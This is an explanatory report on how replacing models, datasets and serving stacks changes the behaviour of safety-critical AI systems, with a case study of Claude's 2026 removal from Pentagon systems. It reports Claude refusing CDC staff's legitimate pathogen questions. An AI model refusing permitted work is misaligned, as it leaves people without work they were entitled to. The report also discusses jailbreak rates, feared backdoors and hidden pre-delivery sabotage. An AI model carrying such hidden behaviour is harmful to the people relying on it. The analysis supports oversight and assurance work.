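# Replacing a Supplier's Model, Dataset or Module in a Safety-Critical AI System: What Carries Over and What Provenance Tools Detect

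## Components, validation and what counts as the same part

Component replacement in an AI system means exchanging one separately supplied part, such as a trained model, a dataset or a piece of software, for another that should do the same job. Engineers do this constantly, usually with little at stake. The stakes are higher when the system can hurt people, because the evidence that it was safe came from tests on the old part. Some replacements are planned, while others follow a withdrawal, such as the removal of Anthropic's Claude models from US military systems in 2026. The most awkward replacements are those that another company makes without telling anyone.

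When a supplier's part is replaced, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still holds for the new one. Someone also has to notice replacements that nobody announced. Tools for detecting these include machine-readable lists of a system's parts, cryptographic signatures, and tests that compare one model's answers with another's. Each tool relies on one of several ideas of what makes two parts "the same".

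### The parts of an AI system and who supplies them

At a hypothetical hospital, patients send messages through an app. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, rates the urgency of each message, and nurses answer the most urgent ones first.

The hospital's system has several parts besides the model, and any part that comes from a separate source is a component. Code first strips out a message's formatting and cuts long messages to length. The message then goes to the model with a prompt, the hospital's standing instructions, which define what counts as urgent. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, largely determine the answer. The hospital has probably never seen the training data that shaped them. The weights need a serving stack, which is the hardware, software and settings that turn them into answers. More code then reads the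 answer and places the message in a queue.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), in guidance published jointly by seven national cybersecurity agencies, gives a similar inventory of models, datasets, system-level software and infrastructure. It also distinguishes the producer of a model from the producer of the system that contains it. A supplier makes a component, while an integrator builds components into a working system and is responsible for the whole. The hospital is the integrator here. Its nurses operate the system, and its patients and regulators rely on the hospital's assurance that the system works.

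Suppliers have suppliers too. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how many products are made: a base model is trained on a large dataset, then a business trains it further on data from its own field to make a specialised tool, such as an app that summarises doctors' conversations with patients. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They extracted such relationships from more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations. Many were upstream in one relationship and downstream in another, so they prefer the term "network". A single cloud company can host other firms' models, train its own and sell finished applications. Their search started from 36 large model makers and missed private deals, so the real network is surely denser.

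End users often have limited visibility into what happens upstream, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of stakeholders in AI supply chains. An integrator is somewhat better placed because it has a contract with its direct supplier, but it may know nothing about the company that rents servers to that supplier.

### What a test result belongs to

The hospital tested the model before using it with patients. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definition of validation from the international quality standard ISO 9000. Under this definition, validating something means confirming with evidence that it meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". Validated behaviour is therefore what tests have shown about one exact component, in one configuration, for one specific use.

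Suppose a hospital's message sorter caught nearly every urgent message in a trial on last year's mail. That result applies to the weights, prompt and serving stack that were tested, and to messages like last year's. If the hospital opens a children's clinic and sends its messages through the same sorter, the trial doesn't show how well it handles messages about feverish infants, even though no component has changed. If someone tidies up the prompt, the trial no longer covers the configuration in use, even though the sorter is still doing the same job.

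Repeating every test after every change is impractical, so engineers argue that a given change cannot affect a given result. They are often right. For example, a new logo on the app will not alter how the model ranks chest pain. Where the argument fails, they have to revalidate, which means testing the replacement for what earlier tests established about the old component. Regulators have their own rules on which changes need approval first. With language models, arguments that a change cannot matter are much weaker than they look, even when the model itself has not changed.

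### Three meanings of "the same part"

If the supplier tells the hospital that it is still getting "the same model", the strictest thing this could mean is that the files match bit for bit. This is easy to check by comparing the files' hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, commonly 64 characters long whatever the file's size. It changes if any bit of the file changes, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

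A hash does not identify who made a file, so the maker adds a digital signature, which it computes from the file (in practice from the hash) with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the owner of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signature therefore supports integrity, meaning that the component has not changed since a stated point. It also provides part of the component's provenance, the record of where it came from, who made it and from what. It is not evidence of quality, because a supplier can also sign a bad model.

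Identical weights can perform differently when different software runs them. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on a reference implementation and on five inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate text from them. They kept the processor, prompts and numerical precision fixed and switched off random word choice. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the small reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5 percent on the reference implementation and 61.9 percent on the Ollama engine.

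Ollama loads a converted copy of the weights, whose hash would differ from the original's, so its result alone does not show that identical weights can behave differently. But LMDeploy, for which the researchers report no such conversion, scored 73.5 percent. They traced the differences partly to default settings, which an engineer can correct, and partly to small numerical discrepancies caused by the shortcuts engines use for speed. These discrepancies can grow because a language model chooses each word based on the words it has already produced, so one different word near the start can change the rest of the answer.

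The effect of changing the inference engine varies widely. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, scored within a tenth of a point on the same word problems across all the engines. But the small reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get round a model's safety training, changed by 8.9 percentage points with the choice of engine. That change would matter more to a hospital or a bank than arithmetic scores. Even within a single engine, according to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), replacing only the routine that computes attention (the model's central calculation) altered the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts, so matching hashes do not guarantee matching output. That figure overstates the practical effect, because altered text is often a different wording of the same answer.

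A looser and more common meaning of "the same" is that two parts get similar scores on tests. Often no stricter standard is available, since a newly trained model will never match the old one bit for bit. But two parts can get the same score while answering individual questions differently, so Pape and colleagues also compared individual answers. On the word problems, Ollama's answers from the small reasoning model differed from the reference answers on 27 percent of questions, while the scores differed by 16.6 points. In many other pairings, they also found more disagreement between answers than the difference in scores suggested.

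Two models with the same score can put different patients at risk. The hospital's old and new models might each miss three in every hundred urgent messages, with the old one missing messages from people who complain vaguely of tiredness and the new one missing chest pain when the patient writes in Spanish.

The hospital wants a part that is fit for the same use, and a test checks only a sample of that use. Nurses who had worked with the old model for a year would have learned its usual errors, perhaps that it underrated patients who apologise for writing, and would have read those messages twice. A replacement that scores just as well but makes different errors removes that protection until the nurses learn the new ones. A part can also be fit for the use because it behaves differently from its predecessor, as one hopes when the predecessor was faulty.

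### Two kinds of silence

A silent substitution is a replacement that nobody discloses to the people who rely on the old part's validation. A supplier or host may change a part without telling the integrator, who is then left with test results for something it no longer runs. It is also a silent substitution if the integrator makes or learns of a change and doesn't tell its operators or regulators.

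The most obvious change that a supplier of AI models can make without telling customers is quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 halves the size of the weights but introduces some rounding error. The savings give a host a motive to use a quantized copy, and there is a fair chance that customers will not notice, because a careful copy can come close to the original on most tests.

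The French government runs a public platform where people compare answers from different language models, and it buys access to some of them from outside hosts. The paper on the platform, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some of these hosts may serve copies at 8-bit precision or lower without explicitly disclosing it, but gives no count of cases. Closed models are harder to check, because the platform's team cannot verify whether an answer comes from the language model alone or whether the company has added routing, tools or further processing around it.

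Price is a poor guide to differences between hosts of the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5 percent of the official price for popular open models but differed considerably in speed and context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. These differences can cause harm even when the host conceals nothing. If the hospital moved to a host with a shorter limit and nobody checked, long messages could lose their endings, where patients sometimes mention their worst symptom.

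### An ignition switch with an unchanged part number

The best-documented case of an integrator's silence comes from General Motors (GM) and did not involve AI. In the early 2000s GM began fitting several small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of turning force. Early versions failed the supplier's tests, but the GM engineer responsible for the switch put it into production anyway. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept an airbag from deploying.

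In April 2006 the same engineer authorised a new switch with a longer detent plunger, the spring-loaded piece that holds the switch in position, and directed that the new switch keep the old part number, against GM's normal practice. From then on nobody could tell the two switches apart without taking them to pieces. GM admitted these facts in a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), the filing under which it forfeited $900 million. The mechanical difference was large, with McSwain Engineering (2014) measuring 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque on a 2005 switch and 17.57 on a new replacement part.

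GM's investigators into the airbag failures saw that the problem seemed to stop with later cars, but could not tell why, because the ignition switch's part number had not changed. In the spring of 2012, some of GM's engineers visited a salvage yard, noticed how little effort it took to turn one Cobalt's key, and sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for fish scales to measure it. A proper study that May found that the torque was below specification in most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 and within it in later production. Slides that the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) published from its inquiry reported 99 percent confidence that there were two distinct populations of switch, although the estimated difference between their averages ranged from 0.9 to 10.7 newton-centimetres. The measurements showed that switches with the same part number differed, but not why.

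When an investigator asked the engineer about changes to the switch, he denied that there had been any that mattered. In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash showed the engineer X-ray photographs of an old and a new switch side by side. The supplier provided documents confirming the change that October, and GM announced the first recall in February 2014.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the delay, told the US Senate that keeping the part number had concealed the change and led to "years of confusion among investigators" (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). In his report, quoted in Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014), he concluded it was "highly likely" that GM's investigators would have finished much sooner if they had known of the change. That seems right, but the unchanged part number doesn't explain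 the whole delay. GM's engineers had traced the airbag failures to the weak switch by the spring of 2012, and the recall still took more than a year and a half.

Accounts also conflict on how well hidden the change was. Fortune (2014), summarising Valukas's report, wrote that no paperwork accompanied it. In the later statement of facts, GM admitted that internal documents recorded the change and that other engineers knew of it. A March 2007 note from an inquiry into another issue mentions the increased force. GM's admission to prosecutors deserves more weight than a press summary. The record existed, but nothing connected it to the part, so the people who needed it did not find it.

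The case is also odd because the new switch was the better one. The undisclosed change put two different parts under one name, so the good record of the newer cars made the fault in the older ones harder to identify. Even a change that improves a part can make the evidence about it unreliable if it is not disclosed.

### Four swaps at the hypothetical hospital

In this hypothetical, the supplier of the hospital's language model now gives 90 days' notice that it will withdraw the model. The weights are on the supplier's machines, so the hospital cannot keep a copy. Four components change before the deadline or shortly after it.

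- Swap A: a newly trained model takes over the sorting of messages.
- Swap B: the test dataset, a collection of sample messages with correct urgency levels, belonged to the supplier and is no longer available. Hospital staff rebuild it from the instructions that the supplier had published.
- Swap C: the text-preparation module, which cleans up each message before the model receives it, does not suit the new model. A coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, rewrites it.
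- Swap D: the cloud host on which the new model runs serves a lower-precision copy of it and does not say so.

Swap C and the rebuilt dataset in Swap B are both reimplementations, meaning replacements built from scratch to do the original's job without copying it. The hospital knows about Swaps A, B and C because it ordered them, but their effects are hard to separate. If the new model scores worse on the rebuilt test dataset, the cause could be the model, the dataset or the new text-preparation module, and the old model is no longer available for comparison.

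In swap D, the host is the supplier, and it changes the model without telling the hospital. If the hospital tests the new model at full precision in the eighth week and the host changes the copy in the tenth, the hospital's test report accurately describes a model that no longer receives patients' messages. To detect the change, the hospital would need something to compare the host's answers with, such as a trusted reference copy of the model. If the hospital tells its regulator only that it has "updated the model", it too fails to disclose changes, namely the new module and the new test dataset.

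## How a forced replacement proceeds: Claude in US military systems, 2026

Integrators seldom choose when a replacement happens. A supplier may retire a model, as the hospital's did, or sanctions may make it illegal to keep buying from it. A host can withdraw access, and a licence dispute can end a contract early. In February 2026, US agencies faced more than one of these at once. On the 26th, Anthropic refused terms the Pentagon demanded for Claude, its family of language models. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the General Services Administration, which runs shared services for the rest of the government, told agencies that its USAi platform would suspend all Anthropic models immediately.

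### From a contract dispute to a removal order

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what came next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

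Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company's training and testing did not show Claude to be safe for either use. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied at a meeting on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to lift its restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

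About an hour before the deadline, Trump issued his order in a social media post that gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a post of his own and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later appeal ruling, dates that order to 6 March and adds that removal had to happen "as soon as practical". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

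Many civilian agencies skipped the phase-out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff it would disable Claude, and on 2 March instructed them to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An orderly replacement would start with that step and disable the component last. One of Anthropic's partners moved to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

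Lin's temporary order of 26 March blocked the government's measures, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. The replacement in military systems therefore went ahead regardless of the court case.

### What Palantir had to rebuild

The hardest replacement was inside Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. The software company Palantir makes the platform and acts as the integrator, with Anthropic as one of its suppliers. The US military relied heavily on Claude within Maven for its classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report.

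Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows its makers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). One of them said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Reuters could not establish how long that would take.

Software that a coding agent wrote will keep running after the agent is removed, but a prompt is more fragile. Its author usually adjusts the wording until one particular model gives useful answers, and another model may respond to the same wording differently. So Palantir could not assume that Maven's existing prompts would still work with a new model.

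The scope of the ban was also in question. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced a compliance crisis, with no clear guidance for products in which "Anthropic-assisted work product is embedded". A contractor can check fairly easily whether its product calls Claude, but without a record it is harder to find out which lines of its code Claude wrote two years earlier.

"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Disconnecting each integration piece by piece and getting the new model through security reviews was the slow part. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

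Kahn also said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, ran on top of existing software, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. This limits the harm that a poor replacement can do, since a person stands between the model's summary and any strike, but a commander who reads a bad summary may still act on it.

Nearly three weeks after the ban, the transition had barely begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps had less to replace. Colonel Arlon Smith said in an interview on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude as part of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude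 AI LLMs*).

### New suppliers and their approval

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon later signed agreements with several other companies, and by September Pentagon users had models from OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok.

Lin's ruling gives some idea of what approval involves. Each time Anthropic offered a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested its security. They then evaluated its behaviour on prompts that imitated real work, and compared the results with those of baseline models and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluation. Before any of this, the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. That is three times the length of the phase-out, but the vetting covered the company, so it is only a rough guide to how long approving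 a model takes.

If the replacements went through the same evaluations, the results would be the best available evidence of whether they can perform Claude's tasks. Officials who spoke to reporters mostly discussed which models users liked.

### Twenty-five power users

Some details are public about one comparison of models, which began at the start of March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. A senior defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had recruited 25 "power users", who already relied heavily on its AI tools, from five military theatre commands. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others to find which best supported military operations.

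The official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adapting the prompts to each model helped it perform at its best. Users had resisted the change less than the Pentagon expected, the official said, even though some had initially expected to prefer Claude. The official declined to share metrics or interim rankings but said that the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation.

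If the best prompt depends on the model, some of the prompts written for Claude probably worked less well when Palantir's engineers first tried them with other models. Testers who rewrite the prompts for each model are comparing combinations of model and prompt. That is sensible for choosing a product, but the ranking then depends partly on how much effort went into each prompt.

The tests also ran on a platform separate from Maven, so they could rule out a clearly unsuitable candidate but could not show how the winner would handle Maven's data feeds, workflows or instructions. The preferences of 25 people will not reveal a rare but serious error unless those people put a very large number of queries to each model and somebody checks the answers for accuracy.

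### Old habits, new errors

Operators who have used Claude for months know which of its outputs need a second look. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to hand over too much judgement to machines. She said in Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk of automation bias in the early stages", when people would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. The nurses in the hypothetical hospital would face the same difficulty.

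Users with the most customised workflows are the most exposed, according to the magazine. The Pentagon picked users of this sort as testers. Heavy users are well placed to notice that a new model behaves differently, but their checking habits are also the most closely fitted to the old model, so their approval is weaker evidence than it looks.

Kahn's statement, made in the week of the ban, was a prediction. It is plausible and modest, but testing it would require error rates from the same operators before and after the change, and the Pentagon released no figures.

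Officials pointed to user satisfaction. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was not a neutral judge, since he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified its exclusion. He was also comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whatever version of Claude the users had last seen. Speed and popularity matter to people under pressure, but a fast, fluent model can be popular even if it is wrong more often.

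Another official gave Vincent a less favorable account of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI models on its unclassified systems. Using a personal Claude subscription at home, this official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official objected less to the models than to the platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. An integrator can install an equally good model and still end up with a worse system if the software around it does less.

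Michael said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by depending on a single model and that it now wanted several. A second model would make the next forced replacement quicker, provided that someone has already tested it in place and the operators have practised with it. But each extra model has its own prompts to maintain and its own errors to learn.

### When Claude left Maven

Michael said on the same occasion that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. By then the 180 days had run out, so even by his account the Pentagon missed its deadline.

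The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Korean news site iNews24 summarised the report the next day in 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). According to the summary, the Pentagon had planned to finish removing them by the end of August but finished about two months late because Claude was embedded in several systems. However, 5 October is only five weeks after the end of August. The summary mentions that Claude had been used in Maven but gives no separate date for its removal there.

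If Claude was still working in Maven until about the start of October, Michael's "months ago" was wrong. But both accounts could be roughly true if "transitioned" meant that a new model had taken over users' requests while Claude stayed installed as a fallback, or that most commands had switched and a few had not. Stanley's estimate in March rules out a very early move for the Iran operations but fits one in late spring or summer. The public evidence does not settle the question.

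For each Maven installation, Palantir or the host could log which model answered each request, identified by the hash of its weights, and the date staff deleted the old weights. The last entry for Claude would show when the installation stopped using it. An auditor would still have to trust whoever kept the log, unless something like hardware attestation backed up the entries, with the processor signing a statement of what software it had loaded. Without such a record, officials and journalists have only recollections to rely on, and nobody can say for certain which model was used for a given piece of analysis in August.

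### Could Anthropic have altered the model?

The Pentagon's stated reason for removing Claude was a fear about integrity, specifically that the supplier could silently swap in an altered model in wartime. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and of hidden biases and backdoors in a black box controlled by a hostile company.

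Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do this. According to company evidence that the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access the Pentagon's systems to alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. Anthropic cannot patch a model. It has to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for use.

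By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. It argued instead that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", before delivery. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that was hearing a parallel case, had already raised this distinction in April, when it asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, as the law firm Jones Walker noted.

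The government offered no evidence against Lin's finding about alteration after delivery, so the finding is hard to dispute, but it covers only the weights. The Pentagon, its contractors and its hosts controlled the prompts and serving stack, which can also change a system's behaviour.

Alteration before delivery is a harder case. Evaluators who imitate real work will catch a model that refuses ordinary tasks, but they could miss one that behaves badly only in some rare situation, which is the kind of fault a saboteur would choose. The Pentagon's worry therefore had some basis. However, it applies equally to the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so replacing Claude with them reduces the risk only if those companies are more trustworthy. Lin concluded that "trust" was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government had left.

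Lin did not believe distrust was the real motive. The Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The government later discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

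At oral argument in the Washington case in May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar argued that if Hegseth doubted his own testing, the Pentagon could address that when deciding whether to buy new Claude models, without a blacklist. Courthouse News reported that Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic could not build the restriction on autonomous warfare into the model, and Dunbar said this was not currently possible.

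### The refusals at the CDC

The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. CDC staff routinely ask questions about dangerous pathogens, which can look alarming coming from anyone else.

The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version. Besides the restrictions that come from training, this version has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which cannot change the model's behaviour and records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. Once Anthropic knew of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome.

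The episode is therefore poor evidence that Claude Gov would refuse orders in a military operation, because the two products share a name but differ in the relevant parts. It is good evidence that an agency had used a component designed for the general public for specialist work, and that nobody noticed the mismatch until its staff ran into it.

### Two courts, two statutes

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The majority relied on Anthropic's open admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent some tasks. These restrictions had stopped tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation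 had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

Lin had read that last dispute very differently, as only a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The record did not show what the executive had objected to, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). If a supplier declares a restriction, a buyer can test for it, plan around it or buy something else. The majority's answer, in effect, is that it can still be unclear exactly what a declared restriction covers, and that a military cannot risk finding out during an operation.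 Both points have merit, and the judges disagree over whether Congress meant the law to cover the majority's concern.

The two courts also applied different laws. The statute before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The one before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" and extends to someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation. A domestic company with openly stated restrictions fits the second wording more easily than the first, which may explain part of the split. The judges also differed over motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

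On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials filed a supporting brief a week later, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported on 21 October. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had replaced Claude by then.

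## Why a replacement model behaves differently

The Pentagon compared models from different suppliers, so nobody expected them to answer alike. Many replacements are much closer to the original. A host can move the same weights to another serving stack or quantize them. A supplier can train a copy further on new data (fine-tuning), train a smaller model to imitate the original, or rerun the original training recipe. Any of these can change individual answers while barely changing the overall score.

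### How many new errors an equal score can hide

In swap A, the hospital replaces its message-sorting model with a newly trained one. Suppose the old and new models each miss 20 of the same 1,000 urgent messages. Both catch 98 percent, but the hospital also needs to know how many of the new model's 20 misses the old model caught. Some of the research reviewed in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) calls such misses negative flips.

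The two scores alone put limits on the number. Let e_old and e_new be the models' error rates on the same messages, and let n be the share that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Every error of the new model is either new or one that the old model also made. If both models get a share b wrong, then:

n = e_new − b

The shared errors b cannot exceed either error rate. So n is at least zero if the new model is as accurate as the old one, and at least e_new − e_old if it is less accurate. At the other extreme, n cannot exceed e_new, because every new error counts towards the new model's error rate. Nor can it exceed 1 − e_old, because the old model must have got those messages right. Therefore:

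max(0, e_new − e_old) ≤ n ≤ min(e_new, 1 − e_old)

For the hospital both rates are 0.02, so between 0 and 20 of the misses are new. If all 20 are new, the new model also catches the 20 that the old one missed, and the result changes for 40 messages. If the two models' errors were statistically independent, about 19.6 of the 20 would be new. Real models probably share more errors than independent ones would, since some messages are hard for any reader. Even a new model that misses only 10 messages could miss 10 that the old one caught, and one that misses 30 must have at least 10 new misses.

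The hospital needs these bounds only if it has lost the old model's individual answers, because with those answers it can count directly. Staff therefore need to save them before the supplier withdraws the model. Otherwise, they will have only a score and a range from 0 to 20.

### The same weights on another serving stack

The replacement closest to the original keeps the same weights but changes the hardware or software that runs them. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran the same file of a small language model, LFM2 2.6B, on a Mac and on a small Qualcomm board standing in for a drone's onboard computer. They tested it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, such as how to continue a search near an airport in a strengthening crosswind with 30 percent of the battery in reserve.

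The model scored 69.3 percent on the Mac and 68.3 percent on the board, a gap that could easily be chance. But 224 answers, about one in nine, changed. The board got 79 questions wrong that the Mac had got right, and 59 right that the Mac had got wrong. The other 86 changed from one wrong answer to another. From the two scores alone, the number of new errors could have been anything from 20 to 634.

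When the researchers reran 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine, every disagreement recurred. An operator therefore can't remove such errors by repeating the question, and a test on the Mac would not reveal them.

The likely cause is that computers round the results of their calculations. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and each chip and inference engine has its own order. Pape and colleagues followed these discrepancies through a model layer by layer and found that small differences accumulated until a different word ranked highest, with no single layer at fault. This matters most when the model's two best candidates for the next word are nearly tied.

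Settings had larger effects in their tests. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts even when the researchers had set it not to change them. It also penalised repeated words by default, which seriously damaged step-by-step reasoning. Switching off the penalty raised the small reasoning model's score on word problems by 11.67 points. But someone has to notice such a default before they can change it, and published results often don't name the software used. Of 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only 820 named the inference engine.

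A replacement can also give mostly the same answers with different confidence. Michelson and colleagues tested H2O Lightning 4B, a model that returns a probability for each option, on 100 questions. The Mac and the board agreed on 97 answers, and each got 80 right. But on 32 questions, the probability of at least one option differed by more than 0.01, and the largest difference was 0.17. If the hospital alerts a nurse whenever the probability of "urgent" passes 0.5, a shift of that size could prevent the alert for a borderline message.

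Converting a model does not always change its decisions. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted four image classifiers and one text classifier to run on several software stacks at 32-bit precision, and none of the conversions it tested changed a single decision on 7,854 images per image model or on 1,938 sentences. These models make one decision per input, and 32-bit numbers leave little rounding error, whereas Michelson and colleagues had used a 4-bit file. At 8 bits, one of the image classifiers, EfficientNet, changed 17 percent of its decisions with one converter and 98 percent with another, starting from the same weights. An ordinary accuracy test would catch damage on that scale.

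### Quantized weights

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a 4-bit quantized copy of a model rounds each weight to one of 16 steps on a scale shared with neighbouring weights. The rounding slightly changes the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The most likely word usually stays the same, but a close second sometimes overtakes it, which can make the output better or worse.

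*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) calls an answer that the quantized copy newly gets wrong a "drop" and one that it newly gets right a "leapfrog". The study found that the distance between the copy's word probabilities and the original's reliably predicted how many answers would change, but predicted whether the changes would be mostly drops or mostly leapfrogs only for some tasks and levels of quality. A copy can therefore be close to the original by this measure even when most of the few answers that change become wrong.

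Public results show that a compressed model can get the same overall score as its original while getting different questions right. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with per-question results. In the median comparison, the score moved by 2.2 points, while 12 percent of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on 198 questions, 17 percent went from right to wrong and the same number went from wrong to right.

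Quantization now changes a model's behavior less than it used to. Median churn, the share of questions that changed between right and wrong, was 13.7 percent among community-made quantized copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8 percent among one vendor's quantized copies of Llama 3.1. In both groups, churn was about five times as large as the change in score. These figures come from records that people chose to publish, so they don't show how quantization behaves on average.

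Even the same quantization method can produce different copies of a model. AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. When Singh drew a different sample from the same collection of text, the ranking of the two methods reversed in five of eight tests. A model that a supplier has "requantized with the same settings" is therefore a new component for the integrator.

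Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a limit, stated beforehand, on how large a difference would count as negligible, or with the answers to the individual questions behind the claim. Some of the claims may well be correct, but a buyer cannot check them.

### Refusals lost while quality held

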